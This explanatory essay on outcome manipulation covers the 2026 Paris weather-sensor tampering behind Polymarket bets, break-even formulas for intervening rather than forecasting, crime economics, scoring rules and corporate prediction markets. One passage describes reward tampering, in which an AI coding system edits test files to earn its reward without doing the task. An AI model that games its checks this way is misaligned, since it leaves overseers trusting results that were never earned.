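# When changing an outcome pays better than predicting it

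## Two ways to profit from an outcome

Many rewards depend on how something turns out. A bet pays if a horse wins, an insurance policy pays if a house burns down, a builder collects a bonus if a bridge opens on time, and a training program gives an AI system a high score if its code passes a test. The recipient can do better by forecasting the outcome more accurately or by changing it. An intervention is an act meant to change the outcome that decides a reward, or the official record of that outcome. Economists discuss this problem as moral hazard, sports bodies as match-fixing, market regulators as manipulation, and AI researchers as reward hacking.

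### The Paris thermometer

A small, probable case of intervention came to light in Paris in April 2026. Polymarket, an online exchange where people bet on events, runs daily markets on the highest temperature in several cities. For Paris it relied on one sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, which belongs to the national weather service, Météo-France. *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the reading jumped by about 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by about 5°C on the evening of 15 April, setting the day's high both times. On 15 April, the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was already falling when the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in twelve minutes, while the humidity dropped sharply.

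*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that bets on the two spikes won 14,000 dollars on the first day and 20,000 on the second. The second winner bet 119 dollars and made a profit of 21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). That bet was twenty times the trader's usual size, and the trader later deleted the account.

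The readings, bets and payouts are all on record, as is Météo-France's response. Its technicians inspected the station, and the agency then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (Engadget, 2026) quotes its spokesperson, who cited "physical findings on one of our instruments" as well as the sensor data. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the 15 April spike. Together, this evidence makes tampering much more likely than freak weather, but it does not show who did it or that the winning bettors were involved. The hairdryer is a guess from online forums, where others suggested a cigarette lighter, and nobody has confirmed either. Accounts also differ on the date of the second spike. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026)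 puts it on 19 April, the day Polymarket switched to a sensor at Paris-Le Bourget airport, while the other accounts put it on 15 April.

The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to OFAC, the French office for combating cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by the ANJ, the French gambling regulator. The ANJ writes only that sensors "may have been hacked". As of early December 2026, no arrest or charge appears to have become public. On 16 July, the ANJ ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket's site on the wider ground that the site promotes illegal gambling. 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026) reports that the company announced a court challenge in August. Polymarket neither cancelled the April contracts nor refunded the losing side, as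 Mealha notes, so the winners seem to have kept their money.

### Stake, capability and cost

The Paris bets were binary contracts, which pay 1 dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) describes how Polymarket builds a temperature market from these contracts. The exchange divides the possible highs for a city and date into buckets, usually seven to eleven, and exactly one bucket wins. A contract's price is therefore a rough probability. If "18°C" trades at 30 cents, traders as a group put the chance of an 18-degree high at about 30%. They can also buy the opposite side, which pays if the bucket loses.

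The 15 April bettor bought that opposite side, wagering that 18°C would not be the day's high. The bettor staked $119 and made a profit of $21,398, for a total payout of $21,517. Ignoring fees, the bettor therefore held 21,517 contracts, bought at an average price of about 0.55 cents. That price implied a chance of roughly 1 in 180 that the high would be anything other than 18°C.

Three quantities describe the position of the bettor, or of any agent (the person, firm or machine that receives the payment).

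The stake is how much more the agent receives if the outcome goes one way than the other. Gamblers use the word differently, for the money they put down. On 15 April the stake was 21,517 dollars. The 119 dollars put down don't affect that figure, because they were spent whatever the temperature turned out to be.

Capability is how much the agent can change the probability of the outcome by acting. Someone who brings a heat source to an unguarded sensor might raise the chance of a surprise reading from half a percent to near certainty, a capability of about 0.99. A meteorologist in Lyon with an excellent weather model has a capability of zero, because the model improves her beliefs about the temperature in Paris but doesn't help her change it.

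The cost of changing the outcome is what the agent spends to change it, excluding expected punishment. If the forum theory is right, that cost was the price of a hairdryer and a trip to the airport, where the sensor stood within reach of a public road. Expected punishment is separate because it depends on the odds of getting caught, which vary a good deal for the same act. In this case, ANJ complains that the platform had no system for verifying the identity of its French and European users.

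Forecasting would have earned much less in the same market. Suppose a careful forecaster had concluded that the true chance of a payout on the 0.55-cent contracts was 2%, nearly four times what the price implied. The same 119-dollar wager would then have been worth 430 dollars on average, for an expected profit of 311 dollars. A person who could guarantee the reading stood to make 21,398 dollars, minus the cost of the hairdryer. Pricing errors as large as the forecaster's are also hard to find, because weather markets are accurate. In *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*, Crosier (2026) studied five years of prices on Kalshi, a rival exchange, and found that the market's implied forecast beat the most accurate single public forecast in six of seven American cities. Overall, the market's typical error was already about 10% smaller than that of the best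 public forecast by the end of the first hour of trading. A trader who brings only the public forecast therefore has little to gain. The break-even stake, above which intervention earns more than forecasting, depends on how the trader's forecast compares with the market's, as well as on capability and cost.

### The event, the record and the referee

If somebody heated the sensor, they changed the contract's outcome without changing the weather over Paris. This was possible because settlement, the step at which a contract's outcome is declared and payment is made, relies on a deciding record, which can be a measurement, a price, a report or a ruling. An agent who wants to be paid can therefore influence the event itself, the instrument or price that records it, or the person who rules on it.

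People can control many of the events that others bet on, though not all of them. A tennis player can lose a set on purpose, but nobody can warm a city by four degrees for an evening. NPR mentions traders who stood outside the Super Bowl stadium to time the national anthem, hoping for an edge in bets on its length. These traders were forecasting, since all they could do was listen. The singer could have changed the outcome by holding the last note. Changing an outcome has real consequences, and they can be far worse when the contract concerns a war.

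Acting on the record can be much cheaper than acting on the event. The Paris sensor is an example from the physical world, and once its data were wrong, nothing inside the market could reveal the error. A price can also serve as the record. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes Polymarket contracts that pay a dollar if a cryptocurrency's price at the end of a short window, sometimes only five minutes, is at or above its price at the start. A trader can win such a contract through an ordinary purchase of the cryptocurrency if it raises the price enough at the end of the window. This is easier when the exchange takes the price from a single snapshot, as Polymarket did until August 2026.

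Records also tend to have other users. Pilots and controllers at Charles de Gaulle rely on the weather station to choose runways and plan take-offs, and the meteorologist Ruben Hallali told Insurance Journal that a false reading "can be dangerous". Hallali noticed the April data because his firm certifies parametric insurance there, which pays when a measurement crosses a set line, without proof of loss. Bets, insurance claims and flight operations therefore all relied on the same thermometer. The stake in any single contract can be much smaller than what somebody gains from a false reading, or the harm it does to everyone else.

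The remaining target is a person. An Israeli journalist has said that Polymarket users pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. The missiles had already landed, but his report bore on the users' bets, and they wanted it worded differently. Referees, auditors and building inspectors hold similar positions. It is harder to estimate what it takes to influence a person than what it takes to heat a sensor, since it may take a bribe, a threat or just persistence, and a person can refuse and then tell the police or the newspapers. The categories sometimes overlap, as when a referee who invents a penalty both rules on the match and changes it.

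### Scores and training rewards

People can be paid for forecasts without betting. A weather service or an intelligence agency can ask someone for a probability and pay according to its accuracy. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster most, on average, for stating the probability they believe.

A simple version goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950. Start with 1 dollar and subtract the square of the forecast's error, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70%. If she says 70%, she gets 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 dollars when it rains and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 when it stays dry, which averages to 0.79. If she exaggerates and says 100%, she gets a dollar or nothing, for an average of 0.70. If she hedges at 50%, she gets 0.75 either way. Honesty pays best, and this holds for any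 belief. With a true probability q and a stated probability p, the average payment is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

and the last term, the penalty for misstating, vanishes only when p equals q.

The middle term gives the forecaster a reason to intervene. It is a penalty for uncertainty, highest when q is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. A forecaster who could make it rain, or keep it dry, would predict that outcome with full confidence and collect the whole dollar instead of 79 cents, and her forecast would be honest. A proper scoring rule removes the reason to lie about a given probability but leaves a reason to change the probability itself. That reason is weak only while the payment is small or the forecaster has no means of acting.

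The rewards used to train AI systems have a similar structure. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system attempts a task, a grader gives the result a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A coding system might receive 1 if its program passes every test and 0 otherwise. This reward works like a binary contract with one point at stake, settled by the test result. The system can score by writing a program that works or, if it has access to the test files, by editing them. Editing them would be reward tampering, which means raising the reward by altering how it is produced instead of doing the task.

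The comparison with a bet has limits. The system stakes no money and cannot decline to take part. Its job is to act rather than forecast, so it is supposed to intervene to some extent. The reward changes the system itself, and the system cannot spend it later. Whether a trained system ends up aiming at the reward itself is a separate, empirical question.

### Manipulating a price, trading on a secret

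Outcome manipulation means changing an event, or the record that decides its outcome, to get paid. News reports often group it with price manipulation and trading on inside knowledge, which work differently and call for different remedies.

Price manipulation means pushing the price of a bet away from what traders believe, without changing the event. Someone might buy thousands of contracts on a long-shot candidate so that the candidate looks like a contender. The buyer pays more for the contracts than they are worth and would lose money on average by holding them to settlement, so any gain has to come from selling to people who follow the price up or from the publicity. Outcome manipulators, by contrast, want the price to stay wrong while they buy, and they profit at settlement. Moving the price of bitcoin to win one of the crypto contracts is outcome manipulation of that contract, because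 bitcoin's price decides the bet.

An inside trader uses information that others lack, without changing the event or the price record. In April 2026 US authorities charged a soldier with using classified information to bet on Polymarket. Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) treats the case as a warning to holders of corporate secrets too. Insider trading takes money from other bettors and may leak a secret, but it tends to push the price towards the truth. Outcome manipulation can also make a market look well informed, but the price is then accurate only about a result that somebody has rigged.

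The soldier's case is close to the line between using inside information and changing the outcome. The Block's *DOJ arrests US soldier accused of using secret intel* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he helped plan and carry out the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, and bet on that capture. He is accused of misusing information, but a bettor who helps carry out an event can also affect it, and has a stake in whether and when it happens. The difference between the two offences is whether he did anything differently because of the bet, which is hard to prove from trading records. Planning to change an outcome also always gives the bettor inside information, since anyone who plans to heat a thermometer has inside knowledge of what it will read.

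### When the payer wants intervention

Intervention is not bad in itself. A city that offers a builder 500,000 dollars for opening a bridge by June wants the builder to speed up the work, perhaps by hiring a second crew, rather than forecast the opening date. The city is the principal, the person or body that sets the payment and cares about the outcome. It gives the builder a stake in the opening date because the builder can change it.

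The same 500,000 dollars also rewards a backdated completion certificate or a quiet arrangement with the inspector. Both change only the record, when the city wanted to change the event itself. An insurer has a different problem, because it wants its customer to lower the probability of a fire or leave it alone. Whether an intervention is welcome depends on what the principal was paying for, but a payment rule based only on the recorded outcome pays for welcome and unwelcome interventions alike.

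## Calculating when intervention pays

An agent choosing between forecasting and intervention has to compare the expected profit of each, meaning its profit averaged over the ways the bet could turn out. Suppose she can buy n binary contracts on an event at q dollars each, where q is now a price rather than the true probability it stood for in the scoring formula above. Her stake is n dollars.

She can study the event before she bets. The study costs c dollars and leads her to a probability p, which we take to be correct, and it doesn't make the event any likelier. A contract is then worth p dollars to her on average and costs q, so she expects to make

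n(p − q) − c

Or she can bet and then act. Intervention costs her k dollars, raises the probability from p to p′, and carries a chance d of a penalty worth F dollars. The penalty costs her dF on average, and she expects to make

n(p′ − q) − k − dF

She pays for the contracts either way, so their price drops out when one line is subtracted from the other. Intervention earns more than forecasting when

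n(p′ − p) > k + dF − c

The difference p′ − p is her capability. Dividing the right-hand side by it gives the break-even stake, (k + dF − c)/(p′ − p).

She can also choose not to bet. Intervening beats not betting only if n(p′ − q) exceeds k + dF, so this comparison does depend on the price.

### A worked example

A trader can buy contracts for 2 cents each that pay 1 dollar if an event happens. A 20-dollar study would show that the true chance is 5%. Intervention would cost 500 dollars and raise the chance to 80%, with a 5% risk of a 50,000-dollar penalty. That penalty costs 2,500 dollars on average, so intervention would cost 500 + 2,500 − 20, or 2,980 dollars, more than the study. Her capability, the amount by which she can raise the chance, is 0.75. Intervention therefore pays better than prediction if she holds more than 2,980/0.75, or about 3,973 contracts, which she could buy for about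 79 dollars.

With 1,000 contracts, forecasting earns 10 dollars and intervention loses 2,220. With 10,000 contracts, forecasting earns 280 dollars and intervention earns 4,800. Each extra contract adds 3 cents to the forecaster's expected profit and 78 cents to the intervener's, so with enough contracts these gains always exceed the fixed costs. From 3,847 to 3,973 contracts, intervention makes money but forecasting makes more.

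Nechepurenko (2026), in *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, derives nearly the same condition. He compares the intervener with a bettor who has no special information and spends nothing on research, so c disappears and the break-even stake in this example becomes 4,000 contracts. The same figure applies to someone who has already paid for the study, since intervening won't recover the 20 dollars. Nechepurenko focuses mainly on borrowing. If the cost of acting and the expected penalty stay fixed, an agent who can afford only 2,000 contracts has no reason to intervene, but she does if a loan lets her hold 6,000.

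Borrowing also helps forecasters. In Nechepurenko's account of informed trading, the smallest informational edge worth acting on shrinks as the position grows, because the research cost is spread over more contracts. In this example, a $20 study needs an edge of 2 cents per contract to pay for itself on 1,000 contracts, but only 0.2 cents on 10,000. A larger position therefore makes both forecasting and intervention more attractive, though intervention gains far more here.

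### Changing one term at a time

The table changes one number in the example and keeps the rest the same. Each figure is the smallest stake at which intervention beats both forecasting and not betting.

| Change to the example | Break-even stake (contracts) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,973 |
| Intervention makes the event certain | 3,137 |
| Intervention raises the chance only to 40% | 8,514 |
| The study puts the true chance at 20% | 4,967 |
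| The study only confirms the market's 2% | 3,846 |
| Intervention costs 5,000 dollars | 9,973 |
| No chance of a penalty | 641 |
| A 25% chance of a penalty | 17,307 |
| A penalty of 500,000 dollars | 33,973 |

The expected penalty accounts for 2,500 of the 2,980 dollars that intervention has to recover. Without it, a 13-dollar bet would be enough to make intervention worthwhile. The cost of acting matters much less here, though it would be the largest part if the agent had to bribe a whole team rather than warm a sensor.

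Low capability also protects strongly against intervention. An agent who can only raise the chance from 5% to 10% needs 59,600 contracts to break even. Better forecasting protects much less, because even a study that finds a true chance ten times the market price adds only about 1,000 contracts to the break-even stake, and such findings are rare. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) confirms on Polymarket data that long-odds bets tend to return less than safer ones in politics and cryptocurrency, though not in sports. Traders who kept buying long shots did about as badly as everyone else who bought them. So for most buyers of a 2-cent contract, the realistic alternative to intervention is to stay out, which is the 3,846 row.

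The agent also has to compare intervening with not betting, because an expensive study can make both forecasting and intervening lose money. If the study cost 500 dollars instead of 20, the formula would give a break-even stake of 3,333 contracts. But at 3,500 contracts the agent would lose 395 dollars by forecasting and 270 by intervening, so she would do better not to bet. Intervention starts to pay only at 3,846 contracts.

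These calculations treat costs as fixed, but Nechepurenko lists cases where they aren't. A larger event may require a larger action, a big position may attract attention, or other traders may suspect a fix and bid up the price. Suppose the attention from every extra 1,000 contracts adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a 50,000-dollar penalty. The expected penalty then grows by 50 cents a contract, which cuts the advantage of intervention from 75 cents a contract to 25 and triples the break-even stake to 11,920 contracts. If every extra 1,000 contracts add 2 points, the expected penalty grows by a dollar a contract and intervention doesn't pay at any size. If suspicion raises the price to 40 cents, the intervener needs 7,500 contracts to beat not betting, and at 80 cents she can't profit at all. In the crypto contracts of *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, k depends on how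 far the trader has to push a price.

### How much the market will sell

The agent can't choose n freely, because somebody has to sell her the contracts. Sellers of long shots are scarce because whoever sells 10,000 contracts at 2 cents collects $200 and must lock up another $9,800 until settlement in case the event happens.

*A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (Li, Chaliasos and Xu, 2026) compares the cost of large orders on Polymarket with the mid, the point halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell. Outside the most liquid quarter of markets, an order for 10,000 contracts cost 6.6 times the mid. Among active markets with one side under 5 cents, 93% could not fill an order for 100,000 contracts on that side at less than twice the mid. In the data of *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), the largest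 1% of events account for 64% of the volume, so most events have little to offer a large buyer.

A buyer who places a large order uses up the cheapest offers and pays increasingly high prices for the rest. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found that the best price level typically held under 14% of the contracts available across the ten best levels.

This hurts the forecaster much more than the intervener. At the 6.6 multiple, the 10,000 contracts in the worked example cost an average of 13.2 cents each, or 1,320 dollars in total. A forecaster who believes the chance is 5% would expect to lose 840 dollars on that order, so she should stop buying once the price reaches 5 cents, however few contracts she has by then. The intervener would still expect to make 3,680 dollars, and she could profitably keep buying until the price nears 80 cents. Fees also hurt the forecaster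 more. According to *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), a test of automated trading strategies, the edges that forecasters chase on prediction markets can be about as small as the trading fee. In this example, a fee of 1 cent a contract would take a third of the forecaster's margin and about 1.3% of the intervener's.

The simple formula gives the forecaster and the intervener the same n at the same price, which if anything favors forecasting too much. Thin trading deters intervention only when there are too few contracts for the agent to reach the break-even stake. With 3,000 contracts on sale, even at 2 cents each, the intervener loses 660 dollars.

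Some exchanges impose their own cap. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that much of the early research used the Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt, which limited each trader to a few thousand dollars. At long odds, the effect of such a limit depends on whether it applies to the stake or the payout. With a 2,000-dollar limit on the stake, a trader can still buy 100,000 contracts at 2 cents, twenty-five times the number needed to break even. A 2,000-dollar limit on the payout would rule the intervention out.

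Li and colleagues want to make contracts on unlikely events easier to buy. They reason that rare events seldom happen together, so one pool of capital can back contracts in many markets at once. With 100 independent markets, each on an event with a 2% probability, $1 of reserves could support about $55 of contracts. That would help honest hedgers and forecasters, but it would also raise n for anyone who can make one of the events happen. Their model takes the probabilities as given, so it doesn't account for the risk that a trader causes an event.

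### The expected penalty

The term dF comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. (Utility is a measure of how much an outcome is worth to the person.) In the letters used here, with U for utility and Y for the income from the offence, the expected utility of offending is

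dU(Y − F) + (1 − d)U(Y)

If utility rises in proportion to money, this reduces to Y − dF, and requiring intervention to be worth more than forecasting is Becker's rule with forecasting as the "elsewhere".

F must express every kind of punishment in money. For a prison sentence, Becker adds the earnings the offender loses to the value she places on her lost freedom and consumption, so the same sentence gives a larger F for someone with a well-paid job. When the only punishment is a fine, F can't exceed everything the offender has, however large a fine the law sets. If the agent in the example has 5,000 dollars in total and faces only a fine, the break-even stake falls from 3,973 contracts to 973.

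Confiscating the winnings is a strong deterrent only when detection is likely. With a 5% chance of detection, confiscation costs the intervener an average of 4 cents a contract and raises the break-even stake only to 4,197.

In the Paris bet, the 15 April bettor held 21,517 contracts. For anyone with a capability of 0.99 over the sensor, intervention was worth about $21,300 before costs. About a 43% chance of a $50,000 penalty would have cancelled that out.

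A principal can increase dF by raising either factor. For an agent who cares only about averages, doubling the chance of a penalty to 10% has the same effect as doubling the penalty to 100,000 dollars, and either change lifts the break-even stake to 7,307 contracts. Raising the fine is cheaper for the principal, because detection takes investigators and courts while a larger fine costs almost nothing to impose. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against offenders who care only about averages is a tiny chance of an enormous fine.

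Becker also thought that real offenders like risk, because in his model that follows if certainty of punishment deters them more than severity. Judges had long held that it does, and Becker cites estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich, from American state data on seven felonies, that usually supported this view. Someone who likes risk is less put off by a small chance of ruin than by a large chance of a modest fine. The evidence is from the 1960s and concerns crimes such as burglary and robbery, so it is weak support for a claim about people who rig bets. There are also other explanations. For instance, offenders may have a rough idea of whether they will get away with it but very little idea of the sentence. Still, if Becker was right, a principal facing people who already enjoy betting should put more of its effort into detection than the formula suggests.

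### Caution, ignorance and conscience

The break-even formula assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about average profit. It also assumes that she knows the costs and has no scruples.

A cautious agent needs a bigger stake to justify intervening. Economists often model caution with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same. For an agent with this utility and savings of 60,000 dollars, a 5% chance of losing 50,000 is as bad as a certain loss of about 5,140, twice the average loss. Her break-even stake therefore rises from 3,973 contracts to about 6,900, so she would still intervene at 10,000. An agent who enjoys risk would intervene at a stake somewhat below 3,973. A 10% chance of losing 25,000 has the same average loss as the 5% chance of losing 50,000, but the cautious agent finds it only as bad as a certain loss of 3,150, which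 is why increasing the size of a penalty deters cautious people more than increasing its likelihood.

A risk-neutral agent who doesn't know the costs exactly can still use the formula by putting in her best estimates, but wrong estimates can lead her to a bad decision. If she puts the chance of a penalty at 5% when it is really 25%, she will intervene with 10,000 contracts, expecting to make 4,800 dollars, when the true expectation is a loss of 5,200. The formula describes when intervention pays, but people will sometimes intervene when it doesn't pay or hold back when it would.

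Uncertainty about the cost of intervening can help an agent who can learn the cost before she bets. Suppose intervention costs either nothing or 10,000 dollars, with equal odds, and she is considering 5,000 contracts. At the average cost of 5,000 dollars, she would lose 3,600 dollars. If she can check the sensor for a fence first, she bets only when there is none and intervention is free, and she expects to make 1,400 dollars on those occasions. A principal who runs many similar contracts should therefore judge their safety by the one whose outcome is cheapest to change, rather than by the average cost.

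Conscience enters Becker's model through Y, which he defines as income "monetary plus psychic". If an agent would pay 10,000 dollars to avoid feeling like a cheat, her cost of acting rises by that amount and her break-even stake rises to 17,307 contracts. Someone who won't cheat for any amount of money has no break-even stake. Becker also expected that education which made people more law-abiding would reduce offences. None of this measures how much people would pay to avoid cheating. That amount may be the largest term in the calculation for most people and close to zero for the few who look for outcomes to manipulate, such as a thermometer reading they can raise. A market open to anyone will attract some of those few.

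### Foresight against control

The worked example may seem to favor intervention because its forecasts are only modestly good. A fairer comparison assumes perfect prediction and perfect control. O'Reilly's *How Much Is It Worth to Know?* describes two imaginary helpers that decision analysts use to make this comparison, a clairvoyant who answers a question for a fee and a wizard who can perform one specific miracle. The value of information is the most one should pay the clairvoyant, and the value of control is the most one should pay the wizard. Matheson and Matheson (2005) treat both as changes to the structure of the original decision.

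*Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams* (Ezawa, 2013) gives an example in which a space agency can send a lander to Mars or Venus, with a 60% chance of success either way. Success is worth 50 on Mars and 100 on Venus, while failure is worth 10 on Mars and −10 on Venus. Without help, the agency should choose Venus, for an average of 56. A clairvoyant who foresees whether the mission will succeed lets the agency choose Venus if it will and Mars if it won't, which raises the average to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64, a gain of 8. A wizard who guarantees success makes Venus worth 100, a gain of 44 over acting without help.

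Knowing the outcome in advance lets the agency respond to it as well as possible, so the value of foresight is an average over good and bad outcomes. The wizard lets the agency pick the good outcome every time. An average can't exceed the best case, so control is normally worth at least as much as foresight.

On the 2-cent contract, perfect control earns about fourteen times as much as perfect prediction. A bettor with perfect control buys the contract, makes the event happen, and earns 98 cents. A clairvoyant also earns 98 cents when she foresees the event, but that happens only 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, she buys the opposite side for 98 cents and earns 2 cents. Her average profit is 0.05 × $0.98 + 0.95 × $0.02, or about 7 cents per contract.

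The wizard has no advantage at even odds. If the contract costs 50 cents, the wizard and the clairvoyant both earn 50 cents whichever way the event goes. The gap appears at long odds, because the clairvoyant has to wait for the rare event while the wizard can bring it about. A bettor should therefore most prefer influence to insight in markets on unlikely events. The clairvoyant can still collect her 7 cents in every market she can see into, without risking a penalty.

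Control can also be worth less than information. The textbook chapter *The Value of Information and Control* describes a building manager who can check for smoke before deciding whether to call the fire brigade. If the manager controls the smoke but can't observe the fire, the expected result gets slightly worse, from −22.6 to −23.2, because the manager can no longer tell from the smoke whether there is a fire. Similarly, a heated thermometer no longer shows the air temperature. That doesn't matter to a bettor who only wants the payout, but it harms an insurer or an air traffic controller who relies on the reading.

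### Forecasters paid by score

A quadratic score pays a forecaster 1 dollar minus the squared error. The forecaster can therefore profit from making an event either more certain to happen or more certain not to happen, whereas a bettor profits from only one outcome. This difference changes which interventions are worth making.

Let p be the true probability of the event and r the probability that the forecaster reports. Her expected score is

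1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²

As with the earlier rain forecast, the score peaks only at r = p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when the forecaster's true belief is the only best report. Squaring the error is essential. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, points out that if the penalty were the plain error, the forecaster would do best to report 0 or 1, whichever was nearer to her belief.

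Put r = p into the expected score and the two penalties become p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p². Both contain the factor p(1 − p), and what remains, (1 − p) + p, is 1. An honest forecaster therefore expects

1 − p(1 − p)

A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.5 expects a score of 0.75. Moving the probability to either 0.9 or 0.1 raises her expected score by 0.16, to 0.91, so she has no preference between causing the event and preventing it and will choose whichever is easier. The maximum score is 1, which she would reach with either perfect foresight or perfect control over the outcome.

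Imperfect research can also raise a forecaster's expected score as much as partial control over the event. Suppose she starts at 50%, and research would leave her at 90% half the time and at 10% the other half. Her expected score would rise by 0.16 to 0.91, the same as if she had raised the event's probability to 90%, so the choice between research and intervention would depend only on cost. If research costs 20 dollars, it pays once a full score is worth more than 125 dollars. Intervention costs 3,000 dollars in the earlier example, including the penalty, so it beats research only if it can raise the score more. Compared with doing nothing, intervention pays once a full score is worth more than 18,750 dollars, which few forecasters earn for a single question.

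For unlikely events, the score and the bet reward opposite interventions. The intervener who raised a 5% chance to 80% made a good profit on her contracts. On a quadratic score, the same act would lower her expected score from 0.9525 to 0.84, because the outcome would be harder to predict. Making the event more likely would raise her score only if she could push its probability above 95%. Preventing it altogether would raise her score by 0.0475. So a forecaster who scores well by predicting that a bridge won't collapse has a small reason to keep it standing.

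The size of the score also affects honest effort. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) study a forecaster who can pay to refine her belief and does so only if the expected gain in score covers the cost. The quadratic score gives little reward for small improvements. Research that moves a forecaster from 50% to 60% or 40% gains 0.01, a sixteenth of what she gets for reaching 90% or 10%. In their setting, the rule that best rewards effort has a V-shaped payoff, which is lowest at the forecaster's starting belief and rises in a straight line on both sides. For an event at even odds, with payments kept between 0 and 1, the expected payoff is 0.5 at the start and 0.9 for a forecaster who reaches 90% or 10%. That is a gain of 0.4, compared with 0.16 under the quadratic score.

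But the V gives the same reward of 0.4 for moving the event's probability to 90% as for learning that it is 90%. A principal who increases the reward for research therefore increases the reward for interference by the same amount, unless the rule is designed not to reward sabotage.

Whether forecasters act on that reward depends on how the action would otherwise affect them. In *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) observe that Brier assumed forecasters couldn't change tomorrow's weather. They model two employees who work on a project and are also paid, by a quadratic score, for predicting whether it will finish on time. If hard work itself leaves the employees better or worse off, by an amount within a suitable range, both report honestly and work exactly as they would have without the market. If they are otherwise indifferent to how hard they work,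 the market may lead them to slack off or misreport.

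## When several people can move the same outcome

The agent in the last section acted alone, but many outcomes people bet on depend on several people. A software release needs a whole team, and some members may have bet that it will ship late. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, worked out what happens when every trader can affect the outcome. By then, Google and Hewlett-Packard had tried internal prediction markets, where the traders may well be the people doing the work.

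### Optimists help and pessimists sabotage

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, employees trade binary contracts on whether a project will finish on time. They begin with different opinions, and each can push the project forward or hold it back. The model measures a push, m, as a change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. A push of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which takes a 50% chance to 73% and a 10% chance to 23%. Pushes add up, so equal and opposite ones cancel. The cost of a push, k(m), is convex, so each further bit of pushing costs more than the last. Holding the project back costs as much as pushing it forward by the same amount.

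The traders dislike risk, to a degree a that doesn't depend on how rich they are. Let b be a trader's final belief, once she has taken account of all the information and everybody's pushes, and let q be the price. Her best push then satisfies

k′(m) = (b − q)/a

where k′(m) is the cost of pushing slightly further. A trader who thinks success likelier than the price implies buys contracts, and the right-hand side is positive, so she helps the project. A trader who thinks it less likely bets against the project and holds it back. There is no break-even stake here, because the first small push costs almost nothing and anyone with a bet gains from making it. The break-even stake of a lone agent came from fixed costs, which this model leaves out.

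Suppose two traders would each pay about 43 dollars to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses them 100 dollars (a = 0.01), and a push of m costs 25m² dollars. The table shows three pairs of final beliefs.

| Optimist's belief | Pessimist's belief | Price | Optimist's push | Pessimist's push | Net push | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 25 cents | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 | $8.50 |
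| 70% | 30% | 50 cents | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | $8.00 |
| 90% | 50% | 75 cents | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | $8.50 |

In the middle row, the traders spend $8 and change nothing. In the top row, they spend $8.50 to produce a net push of 0.2, which one person acting unopposed could have produced for $1. The other $7.50 is wasted, and neither trader can avoid this by stopping alone, since the other would keep pushing.

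In the top row, the two traders' pushes don't cancel, although each has about 110 contracts at stake. The optimist, at 50%, pushes harder than the pessimist, at 10%, because the same push moves a probability near 50% further than one near 0% or 100%. She estimates that a push of 0.1 changes the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points, while he estimates 0.9. If they cared only about average profit, she would push nearly three times as hard as he would. Caution narrows the gap. He has paid about 82 dollars for his contracts and would lose it all if the project succeeded, so he pushes partly to insure himself.

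Ottaviani and Sørensen prove in general that, of two equally risk-averse traders, the one whose belief is nearer one half always works harder to change the outcome. The net effect therefore moves the outcome's probability towards one half, but never past it. It raises the price from 21 to 25 cents in the top row and lowers it from 79 to 75 in the bottom row. A manager who opens a market on a project therefore gets a little extra effort on balance if the project is struggling, but sabotage if it is healthy.

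I would not lean on that symmetry for a real firm, where delaying a release is usually easier than speeding one up.

If sabotage cost half as much as help, a pessimist with the middle row's beliefs would push the outcome twice as hard as the optimist, and the net effect would harm the project. The model also assumes that traders take the price as given and never trade to move it, which keeps outcome manipulation separate from price manipulation.

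### When rivals end up on the same side

Ottaviani and Sørensen's traders bet against each other, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Traders have less reason to compete over the outcome when a third party pays them both. Chakraborty and Das studied that case with a two-stage game in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) and extended the analysis in *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016).

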